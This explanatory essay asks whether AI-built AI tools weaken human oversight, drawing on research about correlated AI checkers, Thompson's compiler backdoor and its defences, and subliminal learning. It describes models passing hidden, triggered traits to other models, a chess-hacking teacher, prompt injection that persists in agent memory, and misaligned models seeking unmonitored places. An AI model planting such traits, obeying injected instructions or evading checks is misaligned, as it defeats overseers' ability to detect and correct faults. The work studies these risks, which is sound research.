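# AI systems that build AI tools, and whether this weakens human oversight

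## Why AI-built AI tools might weaken human oversight

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code. Software companies use them to write ordinary programs and, increasingly, programs that give other AI models their instructions, test them, check their work and release them to customers. Nested AI tooling is software that uses an AI model and that an AI model wholly or partly built. The worry is that it might weaken human oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time.

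Agents do most of this building. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and checks. The model runs in a loop, using tools such as a command line to carry out a task with many steps.

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about returns. A manager gives a coding agent the returns policy and a one-page description of the job in plain English. The agent writes a harness that connects a language model to the shop's order records, the tests the chatbot must pass before release, and a monitoring program that scans finished conversations and flags replies that look wrong. The manager reads the agent's summary, tries half a dozen questions and switches the chatbot on. Nobody at the shop has read any of the code, and perhaps nobody there could.

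Sierra, which supplies AI customer service agents to large firms, already sells a tool that builds such agents. Sierra's *Agents as a Service* introduced the tool, Ghostwriter, as an "agent-building agent". It turns a client's written procedures, call transcripts or photographs of a whiteboard into an agent that handles calls, chat and email. According to the product page, *Ghostwriter*, the tool also generates simulated conversations as tests, monitors real ones and proposes fixes. Clients can inspect what it built before anything goes live, but it is less clear how much a customer service manager would learn from doing so.

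### Nesting depth

Nesting depth is the number of AI-built layers between a person's instruction and the resulting behaviour. Anything a model writes while the program runs also counts as a layer, because no person wrote it.

| Depth | Who builds what | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person writes a program | A programmer writes a web form that shows the last day for returning an order |
| 1 | An AI writes an ordinary program | An agent writes the same form |
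| 2 | An AI writes a program that calls an AI model | An agent writes the chatbot, and a model composes each reply |
| 3 or more | That program in turn builds or checks further AI tools | The chatbot's software uses models to write and grade tests for the next chatbot |

A programmer can read the code for the agent's web form and work out what it will show for any order. The chatbot's code reveals much less, because it contains only the instructions sent to the model, which composes each reply when the chatbot runs. This makes the system more opaque, meaning that people can explain and predict less of its behaviour from what they can inspect. Once AI-built programs also do the testing, the tools people would use to learn about the chatbot are opaque too.

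Depth is only a rough guide to how well a team understands its system. A team that reads every line at depth 3 may understand more than a team that reads nothing at depth 1.

### The argument

The case that nesting weakens oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI-built layers multiply, because each one saves human work.
2. People understand less of the whole with each layer.
3. People cannot oversee what they do not understand.
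4. So faults will arise that nobody sees in time to correct.

There is decent evidence that layers of AI work are multiplying, at least inside AI companies. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2026) wrote that the vast majority of people Clark meets at leading AI laboratories now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code as well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed-door workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One participant, who worked at a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to help train future models by generating around a thousand training environments, which are the exercises on which a model practises and is scored.

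The claim that people understand less with each layer is harder to establish. Toner and colleagues expect that researchers won't keep a close watch on everything AI systems contribute, though they could in principle. Researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's systems, and greater automation would probably leave fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them, with competitors pressing every company to hurry. This is the judgement of workshop participants, not a measurement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a mechanism it calls "legibility collapse", in which agents that work together may settle on compressed signals and private shorthand that are efficient but harder for people to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that even a single agent adds "new levels of opacity" when it takes many steps without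 human involvement.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer must be able to act on the system (causal power), know what is going wrong and which action would help (epistemic access), be in charge of their own conduct (self-control), and want to avert the harm (fitting intentions). The shop's manager has causal power, since the manager can switch the chatbot off at any moment, but has no reason to do so without knowing that it gives customers wrong dates. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) similarly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be in a position to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, which can act faster than people and hand work to subagents.

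Both of these standards require knowledge of what a system does, where it fails and how to intervene, but neither requires anyone to read code. A person can get much of that knowledge from tests and monitoring. This weakens the argument when it is applied to a chatbot with human-written tests, but much less when an agent wrote the tests too.

Suppose the shop's policy allows returns for 30 days after delivery, but the agent's code counts the 30 days from the order date. The agent's tests and the monitor use the same wrong rule, so the manager sees passing tests and no alarms while the chatbot denies customers refunds that the shop owes them.

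### From an unseen fault to a catastrophe

Refused refunds are a nuisance, and an angry customer will probably expose the fault eventually. Unseen faults would lead to catastrophe only under further conditions, so one can accept the argument about oversight and still doubt that catastrophe would follow. The fault might be severe because the system controls something far more important than refunds. It might be present in many systems at once, perhaps because the same agent built them all, leaving no unaffected system to expose it or take over. Or a misaligned model, one with goals that its developers did not intend, might be causing it deliberately. Unlike an accidental fault, such a model could seek out the places where nobody looks. Several participants at the CSET workshop stressed that agents might turn an automated research process towards their own ends, a possibility that Toner and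 colleagues label as more speculative.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without AI systems plotting and arguably without any faults in them. Firms and governments hand over work to AI because their rivals do. The work becomes too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and a company that insists on strict oversight loses business to one that does not. People then gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may have worked as intended. Better testing of each tool would do little to prevent this, and the paper argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

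*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three possible futures. Progress might stall. AI might do most of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Or AI systems might design and train their own successors, which the company calls full recursive self-improvement. In the third case, Anthropic suggests, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

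The same passage allows for a better outcome, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not found, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. Anthropic thinks people will likely keep setting the direction, but what happens to alignment under full self-improvement is among the things it is least certain about. The tools for telling which of the two paths AI development is on would presumably also be built by AI, and Anthropic says that nobody may manage to build and verify them.

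The company does not estimate how quickly errors compound. A month before the June essay, its co-author Clark calculated that an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate would fall to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same fraction and that nobody repairs the loss, so it is best read as a warning about leaving errors uncorrected.

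### What the arithmetic of layers can and cannot tell

The same multiplication works for understanding. Suppose a system has four AI-built layers, and for each layer people understand 90% of the behaviours that pass through it. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) If the gaps in understanding are independent, the share of behaviours that people understand at every layer is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

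or about 66%. Four layers that each look well understood add up to a system in which a third of the behaviours pass through at least one blind spot.

The 66% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the four gaps are independent. Each gap removes 10% of behaviours, so 60% remain if the gaps never overlap, and 90% remain if they all fall on the same behaviours. These limits are an instance of the Fréchet bounds, which give the range of possible overlap between events when only the probability of each is known. For this question, 66% is therefore close to the worst case.

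That is not reassuring, because understanding a chain and catching its faults are different problems. A person has to understand every layer to follow a behaviour all the way through, but one good check is enough to catch a fault. The illustration can therefore make oversight look either stronger or weaker than it is.

This view is too pessimistic when someone tests the final output. The shop's manager could place an order, wait for the parcel, and ask the chatbot on the 29th day after delivery whether a return is still possible. The wrong answer would expose the fault, whichever layer it was in, without the manager having to understand any of the layers. But someone has to think of the question. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four language models and found that they concentrated on normal inputs and expected flows, leaving unusual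 values and exceptional paths unchecked. Human-written tests have the same bias, which is evidence against blaming AI authorship for the gap. It also means that a human tester may well skip the same questions as the agent.

The illustration is too optimistic when layers meant to check one another share gaps. If the tests, an AI reviewer and the monitor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

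*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives evidence of how much AI checks overlap in practice. The study used faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming exercises, leaving out the faults that were easiest to expose. The models then wrote tests either in the same session, straight after the faulty code, or in a new session where they saw only the task description. Tests written in a new session caught about 25% of the faults, against 14% for tests written after the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own work did not close the gap. Line coverage did not explain it either, since nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines of code.

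An obvious and easy remedy is to have the tests written without access to the code. In the experiment, tests written this way still missed three quarters of these faults. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may well do better.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false statements and measured how often two of them accepted the same falsehood. The correlation between the errors in their written answers averaged about 0.25. Put that figure into the formula for two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, and they jointly miss

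0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0325,

a little over 3%, where independent checkers would miss 1%. The second checker is worth having, but it is worth about a third of what independence would promise.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried pairing models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated across families, but the share of falsehoods that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose slightly by another. Choosing a more accurate checker matters more than choosing an unrelated one. The experiment tested short factual claims, so applying its numbers to code review is an extrapolation. If anything, the overlap may be larger in code review, because the reviewer sees another model's work instead of judging the question independently.

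### The case that this is nothing new

Programmers long ago stopped reading the low-level machine instructions that compilers produce from their code. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) recalls older colleagues who used to check these instructions but stopped as they learned to trust the compiler. Dash thinks the same may happen with AI-written code, with people writing specifications and enforcing tests but nobody inspecting the code in between. Dash wants humans to carry out some of those tests, with a named person accountable for them, which would keep someone in a position to notice faults.

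The security firm Trail of Bits rejects the comparison between language models and compilers. Its post *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that a compiler has to preserve a program's meaning, while a language model gives no such guarantee. In a small experiment, three leading models of the time translated a one-line function that adds one to a number from C into Python. All three gave the same natural answer and missed that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. A better model alone would not fix this, because an exact translation depends on what the original programmer intended for such numbers, which the code does not record.

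One response is to supply the missing guarantee with formal proofs. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which a person writes an exact specification and a language model writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The rest of the toolchain verifies the result, so people almost never need to read what the model wrote. With this check, leaving the code unread weakens oversight very little. But somebody has to write the specification, and "be helpful to customers" would be much harder to specify exactly than a returns deadline.

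The compiler comparison leaves out another point in the optimists' favour, that AI can explain and test code as well as write it. A manager who inherited an undocumented program in 1995 had to find its author or a patient expert, whereas today's manager can get an answer from an agent within a minute. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change to its code. But AI explanations restore understanding only if they are right, and Trail of Bits describes one that was wrong. When the firm's plagiarism-detection tool crashed, a user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a pull request, a proposed change for others to review before it enters the codebase. The engineer who had written the function found the explanation plausible, and the change did stop the crash, but the tool's output disappeared too. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names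 differed only in capitalisation. The existing tests and an engineer who knew the code caught the mistake, and a team without both might not have. That is one reason to care whether overseers keep their skills once they stop writing code.

Participants at the CSET workshop did not settle the matter either. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a feedback loop that could impair people's ability to understand and control the technology, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. In discussion, participants affirmed the concern that oversight would decline as AI took on more of the research. They disagreed mostly about how far automation would go, and specifically about whether AI would take on nearly all of the research.

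The workshop report describes several ways this could turn out. Automation might speed up further automation until human involvement and understanding drop towards zero, or it might spread while capabilities level off early. Some tasks might resist automation and slow the whole process to a pace that people can follow. Work that only people can do might also keep appearing in new forms. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will show in advance which of these will happen, because each side can explain the other's findings without changing its own view. For example, when AI fails at a task, some people will see a lasting bottleneck, while others will see a missing tool that somebody will soon supply.

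The disagreement continued after the workshop. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that it is correct to treat AI as a normal technology unless some discontinuity occurs, and gave reasons not to worry about recursive self-improvement. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Toner and colleagues would like to see, among other figures, how often people review or intervene in the work that AI companies delegate to AI. When they wrote, nearly everything known about automation inside those companies came from what the companies chose to release.

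## Hidden behaviour passed on by compilers and by language models

A manager who reads all the code behind the returns chatbot can find the wrong date rule, but some behaviour is not in anything the manager could read. A compiler can put a backdoor, a secret way past a program's security, into software whose source code is clean. A language model can pass a trait to another model through lists of numbers that seem unrelated to the trait. Researchers have demonstrated both, and people have a much better defence against compiler backdoors than against traits passed between models.

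### A backdoor that appears in no source code

A compiler turns the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it compiles, then use the old version to compile each new one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how to hide a backdoor in this process.

The lecture starts with a harmless case. C programmers write certain unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter. Suppose they want the compiler to accept a new one, \v, for the vertical tab. At first the compiler's source code has to give the character's number, 11, because the old compiler would reject \v. After installing the new version, they can replace the 11 with \v and compile again. The number 11 now appears nowhere in the source code, but every later compiler still gets it from the machine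 code of the one before.

An attacker can make malicious code persist in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that checks whether it is compiling the login program. If so, it inserts instructions to accept a password that the attacker has chosen.
2. Add more code that checks whether the compiler is compiling its own source. If so, it inserts both additions into the result. This takes a program that can reproduce its own text, which Thompson and fellow students used to write for fun.
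3. Compile the altered compiler and install it.
4. Delete both additions from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the infected version, which puts both additions back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson's compiler attack takes little code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the programming blog research!rsc, describes running his original code, which consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the infected one was 12,918. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code with the infected version again produced a 12,918-byte file.

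Thompson tried the backdoor on another group at Bell Labs in about 1975, and accounts of what happened differ. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler first published in 2005, says the group never detected it. According to research!rsc, the group noticed that the compiler grew whenever it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually got back to a clean version. Thompson recalls that they broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. The only clue in these accounts is the compiler's growing size, and reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor.

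The backdoor was still in the machine code, as the online essay *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out, and someone skilled in reverse engineering could have found it there. Thompson had made that harder by also subverting the disassembler, which displays machine code in readable form.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Compiling the same source code with two different compilers and comparing the results does not work as a check for hidden behaviour, because even two compilers without hidden behaviour almost never produce the same machine code. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that avoids this problem from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998.

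Suppose a company distrusts its compiler, A. It has the source code *s* from which A was supposedly built, and a second compiler, T, written by other people.

1. T compiles *s*. The result is a compiler, B.
2. B compiles *s*. The result is another compiler, C.
3. The company compares C with A, bit for bit.

If *c*(*s*, X) stands for the result of compiling *s* with X, the test is whether

A = *c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, T)).

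B's machine code will look quite different from A's, because a different compiler produced it. But B should behave as A does, since the same source code describes both. Two programs that behave alike give the same output for the same input, and here the input is *s*. So if A is clean and came from compiling *s* with itself, C will match it exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, B does not, because A had no part in making B. C will then be clean too, and the comparison will fail. (If an older version of the compiler built A, T compiles the older version's source code in the first step.)

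Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. T and the computer that runs it may be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as nothing in them affects this particular result. T must also interpret the programming language as *s* requires. The compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives exactly the same output.

Determinism is hard to achieve. When research!rsc rebuilt the infected compiler, the result at first differed from the original only because the machine code included the name of the source file. Other builds record the time or the user's name. Wheeler recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself. He often found that it could not, sometimes because an organisation had not recorded everything that went into the original build. A failed comparison therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

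A perfect match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is malicious. That is a big improvement, though, because source code is far easier to read than machine code.

The shared errors that weaken AI checkers are less of a problem for this method. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers who worked separately from the same specification wrote programs that tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts that two compilers might likewise share an honest mistake. But Thompson's attack requires clever, deliberate code that copies itself, and two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same code by accident. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It detected a known backdoor in one and, after many failed attempts, also worked on GCC, a large compiler in industrial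 use.

### A preference passed on through numbers

AI companies often train one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can produce a cheaper version of a model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

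The researchers prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls and had this "teacher" generate number sequences, discarding any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a second copy of the model, the "student", on the remaining numbers, without the prompt about owls. In tests with different animals and trees, students asked for their favourite named the teacher's more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone did not explain the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

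Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an IBM article by Brodsky based partly on an interview with Cloud, describes a similar experiment with step-by-step reasoning. The misaligned teacher's reasoning looked correct, but students trained on it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, unlike students of aligned teachers.

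The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. A base model is the trained model from which a developer derives more specialised versions. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the teacher has moved a small distance *d* from there in acquiring its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J*d*, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. One training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by

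*m* = ηJᵀJ*d*,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

*m* · *d* = η‖J*d*‖² ≥ 0.

So whatever the input is about, the student either moves towards the teacher or, if J*d* is zero, stays where it is. The argument needs a shared starting point, because otherwise *d* would not mean the same thing in both models. It covers only one small step and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be.

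The result doesn't directly cover the owl experiment either, since that teacher got its preference from a prompt and its parameters never changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In the models they studied, a prompt such as "You love cats" has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the training data, almost none of the preference passed to the student. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the model did not produce the preference, and those preferences did not pass to the student either.

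### What later experiments found

Researchers soon disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. They found that the effect vanished when they trained the whole model.

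Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* but drew a different conclusion. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained in full. But full training also passed on the preference with far more data. The effect therefore seems fragile, but not an artefact, and the conditions that strengthen it, small add-ons and large datasets, are ordinary in practice.

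In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it, which is much closer to Thompson's backdoor than a simple, harmless trait like a love of cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never on prompts with men's names or no name.

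In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this tendency. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text itself. But students learned a third skill, counting letters, partly from ordinary written answers.

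Using a different base model is a partial defence. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number sequences, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. The table gives their results for the Pythia family of models. Its last row pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

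| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

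A trait can evidently pass between different models, but it is usually much weaker in the student. In one exception, the preference rose by 61 points even though both the starting parameters and the data order differed. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after very long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

The defence looks weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In these experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and using the same model for both gave no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues warn that companies increasingly use this kind of training. Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even when no animal appears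 in the text. When the researchers left those out, much less of the preference passed, and in one test between models of different sizes almost none did.

A similar result came from an experiment called phantom transfer, in which teacher models answered ordinary questions and passed their preferences to other models despite heavy filtering. Feng and colleagues report that later work found traces of the preference in the answers, and that people and AI judges could often spot these traces by reading. Much of what passes between unrelated models therefore seems to carry meaning that a better filter might catch. Signals that no reader can find pass most strongly between models with a common origin.

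### Diversity without an exact comparison

Bringing in an unrelated tool makes hidden inheritance less likely for both compilers and language models. With compilers, but not with language models, it also gives a clear test, which is whether the results match. Suppose a company worries about the teacher model that wrote its training data, so it has an unrelated model write a second set and trains another student on that. The two students will differ in countless ways, nearly all of them harmless. A language definition specifies what a compiled program should do, but nothing specifies which numbers a model should write when asked to continue a sequence, so even two teachers with no hidden behaviour will write different ones.

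Making language models deterministic would not solve this. If a company could repeat a training run exactly, it could confirm that a particular dataset and base model produced the student. This is like checking whether a compiler can reproduce itself, and a compiler with Thompson's backdoor passes that check.

The remaining option is to compare how the students behave, which works only if someone asks the right questions. The researchers who found the preference for owls knew to ask about animals, and even then a direct question can miss the trait. Feng and colleagues report that many of their students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word. But the same students mentioned their teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

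Another option is to examine the student itself instead of its training data, much as a reverse engineer examines machine code. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that looks for a hidden trait in the parameters of a single trained model. The method identified the trait of nearly every student tested. This is encouraging because it means that a trait invisible in the training data can still be detected in the model. But those traits were topics and preferences, such as a liking for an animal. A rule that applies only when a certain kind of name appears may be harder to find.

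### Whether AI agents revive Thompson's problem

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions and follows them, an attack known as prompt injection. The instructions stay in the agent's record of the conversation. If the agent summarises the record to save space, the summary may contain them too, and so may whatever the agent writes next. Schneier and Raghavan call this "Ken Thompson's 'trusting trust' attack all over again."

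The comparison is right about persistence, since a corrupted system helps to produce its own next state, but it is less convincing about concealment. The record of a conversation is text, so a person can read it and find the instructions. Deleting the record also removes them, though Schneier and Raghavan rightly note that the agent then loses everything else it had in memory. Thompson's victims could not find the backdoor by reading all the source code, or remove it by rebuilding everything from that code.

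Schneier and Raghavan also say that backdoors survive fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises. This is a closer parallel with Thompson's compiler, and the result from the French-speaking student supports part of it. But Thompson's backdoor copied itself perfectly, while the students in *Beyond Owls* always showed less of the trait or skill than their teachers. If each generation kept 23.5% of the previous one's tendency, the third generation would have about 1% of the original (0.235³ = 0.013). This is only an illustration, because the experiments covered a single generation and the loss may not be constant. It suggests that a hidden trait could fade over a long chain of models unless something renewed it.

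What the AI produces also matters. In a post on the blog Sutter's Mill, *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"*, a C++ specialist cites Schneier and Thompson to explain a personal rule that no AI-written change goes into production code unless the blogger or a trusted expert has reviewed it in detail and fully understands it. The rule is sensible, but it is an odd lesson to draw from Thompson, who showed that reviewing source code can fail completely. Review works better for coding agents because, like programmers and unlike compilers, they write source code. Anything malicious they put into a program has to be somewhere in text that a reviewer can read, even if it is well disguised.

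Nested AI tooling doesn't automatically recreate Thompson's problem. The agent that built the returns chatbot could not have passed on a hidden trait just by writing its harness, because the language model inside had already been trained. The problem returns when one model's output trains another, and that output can be scores as well as written text. In training exercises like those that the CSET workshop participant generated with AI tools, an AI judge may do the scoring. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores can pass on its traits, such as rudeness or harshness. Transfer failed in three of the twelve combinations of model and trait tested, and even where it occurred, the trained model's behaviour did not always change.

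Even so, programmers have trusted compilers for decades without much harm. research!rsc observes that almost nobody checks whether the programs they run match the published source code, but "for the most part nothing bad happens". Attackers have easier options than Thompson's attack, such as slipping malicious code into a popular software package. But in 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected compilers for the language Delphi, and every program those compilers then built was infected too.

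The reply is strong for compilers, but much of it doesn't apply to language models. A good record is weaker evidence against an attack designed to go unnoticed, but experts can also check compilers using a definition of the language, large test suites and Wheeler's method. For Go, anyone can start from an early compiler written in C and rebuild each later version in turn, so no compiler has to compile itself. The project's developers used such rebuilding to verify the Go tools that come with the operating system Ubuntu, without using Ubuntu.

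The compiler record also reflects how few people both want to sabotage a compiler and are in a position to do it. Subliminal learning can happen without a saboteur, because a teacher model can pass on a trait that nobody knows it has. However, the researchers in these experiments planted the traits themselves and then looked for them, mostly in models much weaker than today's best, and they did not document harm from any model in public use.

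Cloud is somewhat reassured by the need for a shared base model. Brodsky quotes Cloud as saying that this leaves "only a limited number of settings" for developers to worry about. Tang and colleagues have since weakened that assurance for students that learn from probabilities. One of the remaining settings is also ordinary, since a company that wants a good teacher for its next model may well choose its own latest model, built on the same base.

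## How much software is written and reviewed by AI

Most software companies don't train language models. They delegate to AI by having one agent write code and sometimes having another review it. Much of the evidence on how common this has become is from GitHub, where many developers store code and discuss changes to it. There is plenty of data on AI-written code but very little on AI-written software that itself uses AI.

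### Code written by agents

Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as a line in each commit (a saved set of changes) naming the agent as co-author, or a file of instructions for the agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026, and between 31.63% and 38.23% by the end of May. Younger projects adopted agents more often, but project size made little difference.

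AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests in about a million code repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. AI agents co-authored 2% of the pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), by the programming-tool company JetBrains, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said that agents had fully written about 47% of it, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% with none. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and this share was about twice as high in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report even higher shares,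 at least 75% of new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

These figures differ partly because they count different things. The first study counts a project as an adopter even if an agent wrote only one of its thousands of commits. AI World counted individual pull requests, and JetBrains asked about the code itself. JetBrains also asked about paid work, much of which is private, and did so a few months after the February estimate, during a period of rapid growth.

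Traces also miss much of agents' work, because developers can switch them off in an agent's settings. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests to the files that set up servers and networks. It attributed 10,779 of them to agents whose involvement was disclosed, 27,842 to "silent" agents and 199,343 to people. Counting only the disclosed ones would put the agents' share at 4.5%, when it was at least 16%. AI World's 10% also relies on disclosure, so the real figure for those repositories is probably higher.

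The three averages in JetBrains' survey add up to 112% because developers picked a range for each kind of code and JetBrains used the midpoints. A developer who chose 81–99% for agents and 1–20% for each of the other two would count as 90 + 10.5 + 10.5 = 111%. Scaling the averages down to total 100% would put the agents' share at about 42%. The survey does separate code that agents generated from code they helped with, whereas a co-author line is the same whether the agent wrote a whole program or corrected one function.

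None of these counts shows whether a person read the code. Dan Shapiro's six levels of AI-assisted programming, numbered zero to five, are more useful here. The software developer Willison (2026) describes them in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, using suggestions from AI |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them fully |
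| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, while agents do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications to a "black box" that produces software |

Shapiro's levels measure how much work a person hands over to AI, while nesting depth counts the layers that AI built. A simple web form can be at depth 1 and level 5. Code that a JetBrains respondent described as fully written by agents could come from level 3, where a person reviews it, or from level 5, where nobody does.

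Shapiro knew only a handful of people working at Level 5, in teams of fewer than five. Willison talked to one such team at the company StrongDM, and nobody on it ever looks at the code. Much of its agents' work goes into tests, tools and simulations of other systems, while the people design the process meant to prove that the software works. Some team members had more than 20 years of experience with systems that must be highly reliable, and Willison found the team's results convincing. A team at OpenAI has made human review optional.

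### Who reviews the agents' code

In the usual GitHub workflow, somebody reviews a pull request before the project merges it (adds it to the codebase). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, all in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. For comparison, the paper also examined repositories with pull requests by both agents and people. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts, are shares of all pull requests in each group.

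| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
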